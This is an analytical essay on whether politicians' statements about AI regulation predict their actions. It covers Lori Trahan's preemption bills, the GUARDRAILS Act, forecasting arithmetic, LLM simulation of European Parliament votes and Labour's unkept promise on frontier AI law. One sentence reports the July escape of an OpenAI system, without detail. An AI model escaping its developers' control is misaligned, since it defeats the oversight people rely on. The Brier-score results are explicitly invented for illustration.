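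The House is a better comparison because two people were involved throughout. In 2024 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, led an evenly split 24-member House task force on AI. Its report that December made more than 80 recommendations. R Street complains that the report was often general and left the important details for later, which may be why both parties could sign it.

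In January 2025 President Trump repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and in May, the week after Cruz's hearing, the House committee vote on the moratorium followed party lines. By then all four triggers were present. Republicans were defining the problem as a race with China, and they were proposing a moratorium on state rules instead of a licence for companies. The companies had changed their advice, and Republicans had put the moratorium in a budget bill, which almost always divides the parties. In June 2026 Lieu and the other heads of a House commission on AI said that a new draft from Obernolte "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

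The split is not complete, though. The 203 state lawmakers who signed that month's letter against the draft's freeze on state laws, including Doug Fiefia, were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in what Trump officials said and did about AI after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, in April 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that by November, members of both parties supported making frontier developers follow a risk-management framework. So the parties in Congress seem to disagree more about who should regulate AI, and how much, than about whether the most powerful models are dangerous.

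Suppose that two members of Congress, one from each party, called for a federal licensing agency in May 2023. The Democrat's statement adds little to a forecast made in 2026, because her party has since moved closer to that position and would pull her toward it anyway. The Republican's party has moved against the idea, which gives him a new reason to drop it. If he has repeated his call since early 2025, the forecaster should give the later statement most of the weight, because he made it against his party's line. If he hasn't, the forecaster should expect him to act much like the average Republican, but shouldn't record a broken promise unless he votes against such an agency.

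His 2023 statement is still worth keeping because he made it before there was a party line to follow. If Republican leaders relax their position, a campaign group should first call the members who wanted rules before the split.

### Three versions of Trahan's bill

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, is a good test because she changed her terms twice within six months and put them in writing each time. During the committee's debate on the moratorium in May 2025, she said that a ten-year ban on state AI rules showed that Republicans were loyal to "Big Tech and the wealthy" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan Rips GOP Giveaway to Big Tech Billionaires in Reconciliation Package*). A year later, advocates who had heard that she was negotiating with Obernolte reminded her of that fight and urged her to "reject any deal that would preempt state AI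 laws" in a letter published by Tech Oversight Project (2026).

She and Obernolte released such a deal on 4 June 2026. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would have stopped states from having "any law or regulation specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still have regulated what happened after a company released a model and applied general laws, such as consumer protection laws. The ban and the draft's section on outside audits would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

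On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. It kept the parts of the June draft that dealt with the most powerful models and narrowed the ban. States could not impose new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Her office said the clause was aimed at frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The summary lists no expiry date for the clause.

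Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline that switched to floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in place. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had not released the full text as of 29 November. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new AI with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

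The table shows what each version would mean for four kinds of state law. The entries for two of the three versions are interpretations of short summaries, and courts might read the final wording differently.

| State law | June draft | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety rules stricter than the federal ones | Blocks them | Blocks them | Allows them |
| Frontier safety rules weaker than the federal ones | Blocks them | Blocks them | Blocks them |
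| Public summaries of training data, as in California's AB 2013 | Blocks them | Probably allows them | Probably allows them |
| Rules on employers' use of AI in hiring | Allows them | Allows them | Allows them |

Trahan's exact words on preemption are easier to reconcile with her later acts than a summary saying that she "opposed preemption" in 2025 and "supported preemption" in 2026, which would suggest that she had reversed herself. In 2025 she attacked a ten-year ban that came with no federal safety rules. In June 2026 she told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, "I will preempt, but only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard." She added that a bill blocking state laws without a meaningful federal standard would be a moratorium, and that she wouldn't sign on to one.

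### Testing each explanation

The best evidence that Trahan was insincere is the gap between her condition and the June draft. The draft blocked state rules on developing any AI model, but it placed its main safety duties on companies that had trained a frontier model and earned more than $500 million a year. States would therefore have lost the power to regulate how smaller companies developed their models, without strong federal rules to replace their own. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, head of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), who called this a "generational mistake". Trahan also stated her condition after publishing the draft, when she needed a way to defend it.

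But she had outlined much the same position beforehand. Rep. Lori Trahan's office reports that in a May op-ed she proposed turning the strongest state provisions into a federal standard for model development, while leaving states free to protect people from AI systems that discriminate, deceive or endanger. She also took her position publicly and lost support for it. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts against the freeze, and local groups including Common Cause wrote to her in protest. An insincere opponent of preemption could have reached a quieter deal. But co-writing what could become the first comprehensive federal AI law would attract any ambitious legislator, so losing some supporters at home doesn't prove she acted from conviction.

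Trahan attributed her urgency to new information, telling Hendrix that Mythos had "demonstrated in an instant" that AI comes with enormous risk. The timing fits, and Trump officials with very different political interests from hers also changed their approach after Mythos. This is decent evidence that the news was pushing people towards federal action. The news explains much less about their positions on state laws, because someone alarmed by Mythos could want one strong federal regulator or could want every state to keep whatever protection it had.

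Comparing Trahan with Obernolte suggests that information was not the main cause of her November change. He had followed the same incidents, including the July escape of an OpenAI system that a Republican cosponsor mentioned when the bill was introduced, but his view of state laws had held steady. MeriTalk's *Obernolte* reports that in February 2026 he said any federal framework had to make clear which matters were off limits to the states. If new facts about AI had made the case for floor preemption, he might have moved at least partway toward it. But he may have been persuaded of the danger and still thought that fifty sets of stricter rules were the wrong answer.

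Changes to the bill explain most of what happened between June and July. Several people who judged both versions viewed the second more favorably. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the June draft was harmful on balance because it overrode state laws so broadly. He called the July bill, the FRONTIER Act, "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the draft because its ban on state laws reached too far, and backed the bill after the sponsors narrowed the ban. Trahan's office selected these quotations, and its list includes several people who still wanted changes. ARI also thought the July bill needed "critical changes". Even so, the revision addressed a specific objection that critics had made in public, and Trahan had called the draft an "opening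 bid" before she revised it.

The change between July and November is the hardest to reconcile with her earlier words. When the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Trahan praised it for giving developers "a single, clear national standard to build on" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). Under floor preemption, the standard would be the same everywhere only if no state chose to go further. She had not promised to keep the July wording, so she didn't break a commitment to voters, but the companies and Republicans who supported the bill for its uniform standard have some reason to feel misled.

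The shift in House control explains this change well. Until 3 November, Trahan needed Republicans to bring the bill to a vote in the House. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Sixteen days after the election, with a Democratic House due in January, Trahan published terms that he hadn't accepted. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) had predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably use the party's own framework instead of her bipartisan deal. That forecast relied on who would hold power and what Democrats wanted, not on whether she was sincere.

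A new party line could also explain her shift, and the timing fits both that and the change in power. Democrats had been criticizing her deal since June, and after the election she may have needed to satisfy them to stay in charge of the bill. If she always preferred a floor and could only now ask for it, she will fight to keep it in 2027, but if she accepted it to satisfy her colleagues, she may give it up once they let her.

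The record suggests that Trahan was willing to trade some state powers for federal rules throughout 2026, and that she asked for more in return when her bargaining position improved. Insincerity is possible, but a rewritten bill and an election win explain more. Her most consistent demand was that states keep their authority over how people and companies use AI. She called this a red line in June, and none of the three versions crosses it.

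The real test will come when she has to give something up. Even with 56 senators, Democrats would need at least four Republicans to pass most bills in the Senate, and Trump could still veto the result. If Senate Republicans offer her the July version in 2027 and she refuses, observers will know that she values the floor more than passing a bill. If she accepts, the floor was another opening bid. Senate talks that were partly about the same trade stalled in September 2026 before anyone had to choose.

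### Should changing one's mind count against a politician?

Campaign groups have a practical reason to prefer consistent politicians. They must choose which candidates to support based on how they expect them to vote later, and a politician whose position changes every few months is harder to plan around, even if each change is sensible. New facts about AI also arrive so often that a politician can always cite one to justify dropping a promise. If observers excuse every change that comes with a reason, promises about AI will no longer bind politicians.

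The argument against treating every change of position as a broken commitment is that a politician who held the same views on AI in 2026 as in 2023 would have ignored much of what happened in between. Trahan complained to Hendrix that AI is accelerating while Congress passes laws no faster than before. A legislator who refuses to revise her views for fear of looking inconsistent makes that problem worse. Punishing every change would also encourage politicians to be vague. Hakeem Jeffries's call for "decisive congressional action" is compatible with almost anything he does, while Trahan published legal text that anyone can compare with her next version. If observers count her revisions against her and find no fault with Jeffries, other politicians will publish less.

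Part of this dispute comes from treating prediction and blame as the same thing. A forecaster can be less certain about a politician who changes her mind without thinking worse of her, and a voter can admire the change. A politician can also be consistent without repeating the same position. A legislator who always backs the strictest AI bill that can pass will support different texts as majorities change, yet someone who knows her rule can predict her choices quite well. Trahan's three versions fit that rule, but they would also fit several others. Because it is easy to find a rule that explains past choices, the rule should count as evidence of consistency only if it predicts what she does next.

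The best compromise is for politicians to say in advance what would change their minds. "I will preempt, but only if" sets such a condition, but "the strongest possible" standard is too vague to check. A condition such as "only if outside auditors can inspect the models before release" would let a politician respond to events while letting observers check whether she had kept her word. She would be keeping it if she changed position after the condition was met, but would owe an explanation if she changed without it. That explanation deserves more credit if it refers to something that happened after she made the statement.

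### How old a statement can be

Trahan changed her terms for overriding state laws seven weeks after the June draft, and again 17 weeks after the July bill. Her broader view, that states should keep control over the use of AI, stayed the same from at least May to November. Party positions changed more slowly still, over roughly the two years between the Senate hearings. So a statement about the terms of a particular bill probably goes out of date faster than one about which dangers matter or who should deal with them.

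A reasonable rule is to look for confirmation of any statement about AI policy more than six months old. A forecaster should do so sooner if, since the statement, control of a chamber or the presidency has changed, the bill has been rewritten, or the politician's party has taken a position. Confirmation can be a newer statement, a relevant vote, or a direct answer from her office, and it deserves more weight than the original statement if the position has become harder to hold. Without confirmation, the old statement is still some evidence, but the forecast should move closer to what her party and past votes would predict.

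The six-month figure is a guess. It comes from a few cases that drew attention because people changed position, so it is probably too short for the average member, who says little about AI and has no draft bill to revise. It could be too long for anyone negotiating a bill. No study seems to have measured how quickly politicians' positions on AI change. If 10 percent of members change position in any six months, 81 percent of year-old statements would still be accurate, ignoring members who change back, compared with 49 percent if 30 percent of members change.

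A researcher could estimate the rate by taking the members Roe scored in January 2026 who are still in Congress and scoring their newer statements with the same model and instructions. Some scores would differ only because the model is noisy, so the researcher would also need to rescore the old statements and subtract the changes that appear there. Until someone does this, a forecaster should treat six months as a reminder to check, since the right interval could be three months or well over a year.

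## Calculating how much a statement predicts

Once a campaign group has dated a politician's words, chosen votes to compare them with and allowed for her party, it can calculate how much the words should change its forecast. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a statement is among those who later acted than among those who did not. The ratio was 4 for escalation in Slantchev's model of a crisis, but only 1.03 for a yes vote in the example based on the Senate's 99–1 vote.

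### From a ratio to a forecast

The odds after hearing a statement (the posterior odds) equal the odds before hearing it (the prior odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a party has 200 members in Congress, of whom 40 vote for a bill requiring audits of AI companies and 160 vote against it. Before the vote, 20 of the 40 supporters and 16 of the 160 opponents had said that AI could destroy humanity. That is half of the supporters and a tenth of the opponents, so the likelihood ratio is 5. The prior odds that a member supports the bill are 40 to 160, or 1 to 4. Multiplying by 5 gives odds of 5 to 4 that a member who made the statement supports the bill, a probability of about 56 percent. A direct count gives the same answer, since 20 of the 36 members who made the statement voted for the bill.

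The ratio isn't needed with a full count like this one. It helps when a forecaster knows how well a statement separates supporters from others in one setting and wants to apply that to a setting where support is more or less common. The effect of a ratio of 5 depends heavily on how common support is to begin with.

| Chance she will act, before the statement | Chance after it |
|---|---|
| 2% | 9% |
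| 20% | 56% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 95% | 99% |

A statement changes the prediction most for members whose starting probability of voting yes is near the middle. A Republican who starts at 2 percent is still very likely to vote no after a fairly strong signal, and a Democrat who starts at 95 percent was already very likely to vote yes. Applying a likelihood ratio from one group to another assumes that the statement distinguishes yes voters from no voters equally well in both. That is doubtful across parties, because a Republican who calls AI a grave danger is more likely than a Democrat to be thinking of China.

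Silence also changes the forecast, but much less than speech does, because it is common in both groups. In the example, half of the supporters and nine tenths of the opponents said nothing about destroying humanity. The ratio for silence is therefore 0.56, which lowers the chance of a yes vote from 20 percent to 12 percent.

Forecasters go wrong most easily when they multiply ratios. Multiplying is safe only when the second statement would be just as useful to someone who had already heard the first. A second warning given to a hostile audience might come close to that, but ten posts on X in one week would not. If a senator gives a warning in a television interview, multiplying by 5 raises the chance to 56 percent. She may then repeat the warning in her newsletter, but if everyone who gives it on television also does that, the newsletter adds no information and the chance stays at 56 percent.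 Multiplying by 5 again would wrongly raise it to 86 percent.

### Eleven names and one bill

Roe's list of 21 members of Congress who took AGI seriously allows a rough calculation with real politicians. Language models helped to compile it from public remarks, and Roe published it in *What Washington Says About AGI* on 16 January 2026. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the GUARDRAILS Act on 20 March, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii introduced the same text six days later. Because the list came first, nobody can have got onto it by sponsoring the bill.

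The bill is very short. It cancels an executive order on AI that President Trump issued on 11 December 2025 and bars federal spending on carrying it out. According to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium*, its sponsors wanted to stop the government from withholding federal funds from states that regulate AI. The bill sets no federal safety standards.

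No published study supplies the figures below, which are calculated here from Roe's list and the official texts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARDRAILS Act* (2026) lists 34 sponsors, including Beyer, and the U.S. Senate's *GUARDRAILS Act* (2026) lists six. All 40 are Democrats. Of Roe's 21 members, 11 belong to the Democratic caucus, including Bernie Sanders, an independent. Four of the 11 were sponsors: Beyer, Ted Lieu, Bill Foster of Illinois and Chris Murphy. The caucus had about 260 members across both chambers.

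| Democratic caucus | Sponsored | Did not sponsor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Roe's list | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Not on the list | 36 | 213 | 249 |
| Total | 40 | 220 | 260 |

Four of the 40 sponsors (10 percent) were on the list, compared with 7 of the 220 other Democrats (3.2 percent), so the likelihood ratio is about 3.1. The prior odds of sponsoring were 40 to 220, and multiplying by the ratio gives 4 to 7. Knowing that a Democrat was on the list therefore raises the chance that they sponsored the bill from 15 percent to 36 percent. The exact size of the caucus hardly matters, since the ratio would be 3.0 for a caucus of 250 and 3.3 for one of 270.

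Members on the list were more than twice as likely as other Democrats to sponsor the bill, but most listed members did not. Sanders, Richard Blumenthal, Elissa Slotkin, Brad Sherman, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Jill Tokuda were on the list but were not sponsors when the bill was introduced. The list would also have been a poor way to find sponsors, since 36 of the 40 weren't on it.

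The ratio depends on who counts as a sponsor. Maui Now named only 11, the six senators and five House members. A press release from the Office of Rep. April McClain Delaney (2026), one of the five, says that they led the House bill, which explains why an article would leave out the other 29 sponsors. Three of the 11 are on Roe's list, which gives a ratio of (3/11) ÷ (8/249), or about 8.5, nearly three times the ratio from the official lists. Leading a bill takes more effort than signing one, so a higher ratio for leaders would make sense. But the 11 include every Senate sponsor as well as the House leaders, so the figure doesn't measure leadership.

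Even the lower ratio is uncertain. If Roe had picked 11 Democrats at random, four or more would have been sponsors about 7 percent of the time. A standard 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from about 1, which would mean the list is uninformative, to about 10. One person's decision can also change the ratio a lot. If Foster had not signed, it would have been 2.1, and if Tokuda had signed as well as Foster, it would have been 4.5.

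More cases would not solve another problem. The four listed sponsors may be members who work regularly on AI, and such members both talk about it more and sign more bills about it. Roe points out that Foster applied neural networks to particle physics in the 1990s, that Lieu has a computer science degree and that Beyer is taking a master's in machine learning. Suppose 60 of the 249 unlisted Democrats also worked regularly on AI and 22 of those 60 sponsored the bill. That would be 37 percent, about the same as for the listed members, so among members who work on AI, past statements about AGI would not help to predict who signed.

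The bill is also a poor match for the statements, because Roe was looking for people who took AGI seriously, while the GUARDRAILS Act is about whether the federal government can punish states for regulating AI. Luz Rivas, who tried to remove the 2025 moratorium in the House Rules Committee, sponsors the bill but is not on Roe's list. Her earlier action on state laws predicted her sponsorship better than anything she had said about AGI.

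None of the ten Republicans on the list sponsored the bill, and neither did any other Republican. The bill-tracking site Legisletter's *H.R. 8031* lists 34 cosponsors besides Beyer, one more than at the start, and all are Democrats.

Roe's list would have looked much better if the action tested had been co-chairing the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that its three co-chairs are George Whitesides, Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Two of the three are among the 14 House members Roe had listed ten months earlier, which would very rarely happen by chance. But anyone looking through a year of AI news for acts by those 14 people would find some that fit, so an action counts as a test only if the researcher chose it before seeing who took it.

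### How many members a test needs

A researcher can work out in advance how many politicians a test needs. Suppose that politicians who make a specific promise about AI vote accordingly 70 percent of the time, while similar politicians who make no promise vote that way 55 percent of the time. The number needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.70 × 0.30 + 0.55 × 0.45] ÷ (0.70 − 0.55)² ≈ 160

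The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The square brackets contain the random variation within the two groups, and the last term is the square of the gap between them. Because the gap is squared, detecting small effects takes very large samples. Distinguishing 60 percent from 55 percent would take about 1,530 people in each group, nearly six times the number of Democrats in Congress.

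By the same method, a researcher would need about 41 listed members, compared with the 249 others, to confirm a difference as large as the one in the GUARDRAILS example. Roe's list has 11. NOTUS marked at most 17 Republicans as critical. If only 10 percent of their party backed a bill, five yes votes among them would be decent evidence that the label helps predict votes. But they would have an 80 percent chance of casting at least five only if they backed the bill at a rate of about 37 percent. A real but modest effect, say 20 percent against 10, would usually go unnoticed.

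Several votes by one politician provide less evidence than the same number of votes by different politicians, because a senator who opposes one AI bill tends to oppose the next. Suppose 32 senators cast five AI votes each, 160 in all, and the correlation between any two votes by the same senator is 0.5. The usual correction divides 160 by 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the votes provide about as much evidence as 53 independent ones.

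Adding legislatures is the better way to get more cases. State lawmakers have voted on far more AI bills than Congress has, and in some states the parties don't yet vote on them as blocs. A researcher would have to compare each legislator with colleagues in the same chamber and party before combining the results. Otherwise she would mostly be measuring differences between states.

### Forecasting with and without the statement

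A likelihood ratio for the whole of Congress would mix the effect of statements with the effect of party, so a researcher has to test each party separately. For Democrats, she would make two forecasts of each member's vote, one from the baseline facts alone and one that adds the member's coded statement about AI. If the forecasts that include the statements are closer to the actual votes, the statements helped predict them. She would then do the same for Republicans, allowing the statements to count for more or less than they did for Democrats.

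The researcher must test both forecasts on members or votes that were not used to build them. Adding any variable to a model, even whether a member has brown hair, makes it fit the data it was built on at least slightly better. In a group of 17 people, an irrelevant variable can easily seem to explain several votes. The cleanest approach is to build the forecasts on votes from 2025 and 2026 and test them on votes from 2027.

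Another check requires almost no statistics. The researcher randomly shuffles the statement labels among members of the same party, keeping the number of "speakers" in each party the same, and records how well the shuffled labels predict votes. She repeats this a thousand times. If the real labels do no better than most of the shuffled ones, the statements added nothing beyond party. The 7 percent figure for the GUARDRAILS Act comes from an exact version of this test, and most researchers would call it suggestive at best.

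Adding facts to the first forecast makes the test stricter but, like subtracting party, can hide part of what a statement reveals. If a senator joined the Commerce Committee because AI frightens her, a first forecast that includes her committee already reflects some of that fear, so her statements will appear to predict less.

### Predicting votes in the European Parliament

Language models can now make this kind of comparison cheaply. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) gave a model a description of each member of the parliament, told it to act as that person and asked it to vote for or against a proposal or abstain. They compared the answers with 27,770 real votes by 710 politicians on 47 proposals from 2024. The description gave the member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European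 group (an alliance of parties from different countries). To explain each proposal, the prompt included speeches about it by the groups' representatives, without names or affiliations.

The best model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, reached a weighted F1 score of 0.793, where 1 is perfect. For each of the three possible votes (for, against and abstention), an F1 score combines how often the model's predictions of that vote were correct with how many of the real votes of that kind it found. The weighted version averages the three scores according to how common each vote was, so 0.793 doesn't mean that the model got 79 percent of votes right. The model was clearly better than always guessing "for", which would be right about 77 percent of the time but would get a weighted F1 of only 0.666 because it would miss every vote against and every abstention.

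Most of the improvement in predictions came from including the member's party. In tests on a smaller model, predictions from the name alone scored 0.681, barely better than always guessing "for". Adding the national party raised the score to 0.722, and adding all the other facts raised it only to 0.728. With the larger Llama model, a summary of the member's Wikipedia page, which might mention her career and causes, did slightly worse than the short list of facts (0.779 against 0.793).

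Kreutner and colleagues also tested how much the speeches mattered by having the model rewrite each one to argue the opposite side using the same information. Human checkers agreed that 43 of 47 sampled rewrites did so. When the model voted without playing anyone in particular, the reversed speeches cut the number of proposals it supported from 43 to 32. When it played real politicians, they lowered its score only from 0.772 to 0.753. Both scores come from a version in which the model answered without reasoning first, so they aren't comparable with 0.793. Reversing the arguments therefore reduced the model's advantage over always guessing "for" by less than a fifth.

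The model's votes for centrist and centre-left politicians barely changed, but its votes for members of the far left and far right turned against proposals much more often. Kreutner and colleagues connect this to the left-of-centre views that such models tend to express by default. Arguments more easily moved the model away from a politician's positions when that politician's views were unlike those default views. A researcher who used a model to forecast how conservative Republicans would vote on AI should expect the same weakness.

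The experiment didn't test whether politicians' own statements predict their votes, because the speeches came from the groups' representatives, not from the politicians whose votes the model was predicting. The speeches served mainly to explain the proposal, and even a reversed speech on driving licences makes clear that the proposal is about driving licences. The result shows that a model can forecast most votes from party and a rough idea of the subject. For centre-left groups, most of the remaining errors concerned members who voted against their group, which are the votes that a politician's own statements would have to explain.

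A version for AI risk could use three prompts for each senator. One would give her party, state and committees, another would add her own statements about AI, and the last would replace those with the statements of a random colleague from the same party. If her own statements lead to better forecasts than her colleague's, they contain information specific to her. The prompts should leave out her name, because the model's training data may include a good deal about her. Given only names, the smaller Llama model correctly mentioned the European group of 150 out of 653 members at least once. The votes should also be more recent than the model's training data, so that it can't repeat memorized results. Congress's 2027 votes would meet that condition for any model trained before then.

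### A test for the Congress that opens in January

The 2027 Congress offers a chance to record what lawmakers say they will do before anyone knows whether they will do it. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, keep a running list of technology investigations that lawmakers say they will pursue once Democrats take control on 3 January. Each entry gives the date, speaker, direct quotation, source and subject. The entries fall into ten categories, including AI companies, data centres, chips and surveillance.

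Investigations are a better test of politicians' statements than laws are, because a committee chair can call a hearing without the president's signature or the votes of 60 senators. Many AI proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* But a hearing on Nvidia's chip sales reveals little about how anyone will vote on rules for frontier AI.

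The list needs some cleaning before use. Some entries are not promises. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, asked who in the government had influenced Nvidia's decision to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, but didn't say he would find out. The five most recent entries in the version of 24 November all concern Nvidia, so one hearing could make a dozen politicians look reliable. A researcher should count those as one promise, or at most one for each committee. The list also changes over time, and Hendrix and Jackson ask readers to report missing entries, which probably favours well-known members. The researcher should save a copy on 3 January and ignore later additions.

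A bigger gap is that the list contains only people who made promises. To find out whether promises predict investigations, the researcher also needs subjects that a chair could have promised to investigate but didn't. For each incoming chair, she could record which of the ten categories fall within the committee's authority and which of those the chair has promised to investigate. At the end of 2027, she would calculate a likelihood ratio from how many promised and unpromised subjects led to investigations.

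The criteria for judging whether a politician kept a promise have to be fixed in advance. Robert Garcia, the expected chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote "Lawyer up" on election night, and almost any letter to a company could count as following through on that. A sensible rule would ignore letters, which any member can send, and count a public hearing, a subpoena or a published report. A subpoena should count when the committee issues it, whether or not the recipient obeys, because a witness's refusal is no evidence that the chair's statement was insincere. National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress* suggests that investigators may turn to companies if the administration resists their demands. Someone who hasn't seen the forecasts should decide whether each promise was kept.

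Two forecasters would then assign probabilities to what each speaker will do. Both would know the speaker's party and position and any steps the committees have already taken, but only one would know what the speaker had promised. Both should also know about committee job advertisements, because the test is meant to measure what a promise adds to evidence of this kind. For example, National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027* reports that Senator Maggie Hassan, the expected chair of the Senate homeland security committee, has advertised for investigators and for an adviser on AI security and safety.

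The table gives five possible forecasts, all with a deadline of 31 December 2027. Only events after 3 January 2027 count. The probabilities are rough judgements meant to show the method, and the results in the last column are invented.

| Statement | Event that counts | Without the statement | With it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hakeem Jeffries promises a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department | A House committee holds a public hearing on them | 90% | 95% | Yes |
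| Senator Andy Kim says Huang and the commerce and Treasury secretaries must testify under oath to the Senate Banking Committee | All three do | 20% | 30% | No |
| Ed Markey jokes about the forests needed for Democrats' subpoenas | A Senate committee subpoenas a technology company | 50% | 60% | No |
| House Democratic committee leaders ask five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours | One of the five testifies about an incident at a House hearing | 70% | 80% | Yes |
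| Yassamin Ansari says the Democrats' first-day agenda needs to include a pause on advanced AI development | She introduces or cosponsors a bill for such a pause | 20% | 70% | Yes |

Jeffries's promise barely changes the forecast, because a new majority would almost certainly investigate a dispute that Republican committees were already looking into. Ansari's statement, which MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports, changes the forecast most. Few members have called for a pause, so without her post a forecaster would have little reason to expect her to back one. The event being forecast is something she can do herself, because a House vote on a pause would test whether the leadership agreed with her. Representative Greg Casar reposted her message with the word "Yes!", and a forecaster should raise the probability that he will back a pause by less, since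 a one-word repost commits him to very little.

The Brier score measures how good such forecasts were. For each event, the researcher takes the forecast probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares. Zero is perfect, and someone who always said 50 percent would get 0.25. On the invented results, the forecaster who ignored the statements gets

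(0.90 − 1)² + (0.20 − 0)² + (0.50 − 0)² + (0.70 − 1)² + (0.20 − 1)² = 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.64 = 1.03

Dividing by five gives 0.206. For the forecaster who used the statements, the total is 0.0025 + 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.5825, and dividing by five gives 0.117. A lower score is better, so the statements helped.

The statements helped almost entirely because of Ansari. If she had not backed a pause bill, the forecaster who ignored the statements would have scored 0.086 and the one who used them 0.197, so the statements would have seemed to make the forecasts worse. Five forecasts are far too few to judge by. A few dozen, spread across committees and subjects, would still not detect a small effect, but they could show whether the statements were nearly worthless or very useful, and mistaking one for the other would do a campaign group the most harm.

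Squaring the errors also penalizes forecasters for overconfidence, a penalty politicians do not face for sounding certain. Someone who gives a 95 percent chance to a hearing that never takes place adds 0.90 to the total, while someone who said 70 percent adds 0.49. Forecasters therefore have a reason to report the probability they believe, since that gives them the best Brier score they can expect on average.

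## Leaders who had the power to act on what they promised

Leaders with the power to act, such as a prime minister with a large majority or a governor with a bill on his desk, are the clearest test of whether words about AI lead to action. They can't blame a committee chair, the other chamber or the president for a failure to regulate AI, as a member of Congress usually can. But there are too few of these leaders to calculate a likelihood ratio, and the best-known cases tend to be ones where a leader did something surprising. Each case can therefore show only how one leader's words compared with what they did next.

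### Labour's promise

Britain's Labour Party made an unusually checkable promise. Its manifesto for the July 2024 election, quoted by Computer Weekly at the time, committed it to "introducing binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". "Binding" rules out voluntary agreements, and "handful of companies" rules out a general law on how businesses use AI. Based on the record of earlier British governments, Labour had about an 86 percent chance of at least partly keeping the promise.

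The promise carried little political risk for Labour, because it affected only a few companies, most of them American. Breaking it was unlikely to hurt the party much either, because the Conservatives, the main opposition, had preferred voluntary agreements when they were in power and so could not easily criticise Labour for not regulating.

Labour's wording became weaker as the party got closer to having to act. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then its technology spokesman, promised a statutory code that would require AI companies to share information about their tests, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. While still in opposition, Kyle also said that Labour would regulate "urgently" and listed requirements for companies, including reporting plans to train models beyond certain capabilities and testing them under independent oversight.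 The manifesto left out both the list and the promise of urgency.

The King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, was weaker still. In the July 2024 speech, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" on developers of the most powerful models. Bird & Bird noted that neither the speech nor the briefing notes explained what the legislation would contain. Anyone comparing these texts could have lowered their estimate of the chance of legislation before the government missed any dates.

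A draft bill was due at the end of 2024 and a consultation in late 2025, but neither had appeared by spring 2026, according to *The upcoming King’s Speech*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly. The King's Speech that May announced 37 bills, which LabourList's *King’s Speech* (2026) set out. Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) found no dedicated AI bill among them. The Regulating for Growth Bill did cover AI, but its purpose was to let businesses try out new products under controlled conditions where existing rules slow them down.

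The same manifesto sentence also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Labour kept that promise with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made it a crime to create such an image of an adult without consent. Labour also set up the Regulatory Innovation Office, which the manifesto had promised would speed up approvals of new technology. All three promises came from the same party on the same day, so differences in sincerity or audience can't easily explain why it kept only two. Those two had few organised opponents, while the third would have burdened some of the world's richest companies and might have annoyed the American government.

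### Why no bill appeared

Ministers gave a different reason for the delay at almost every stage. In February 2025 newspapers reported that the government was holding the bill back to stay in step with the new Trump administration. By June Kyle wanted a broader bill that would also deal with the dispute between AI companies and copyright owners. In September 2025 Kyle, who had made the most detailed promises, moved to another department and was no longer responsible for keeping them.

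Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. The government's AI policy update that September listed no frontier AI bill. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government also rejected an emergency "kill switch".

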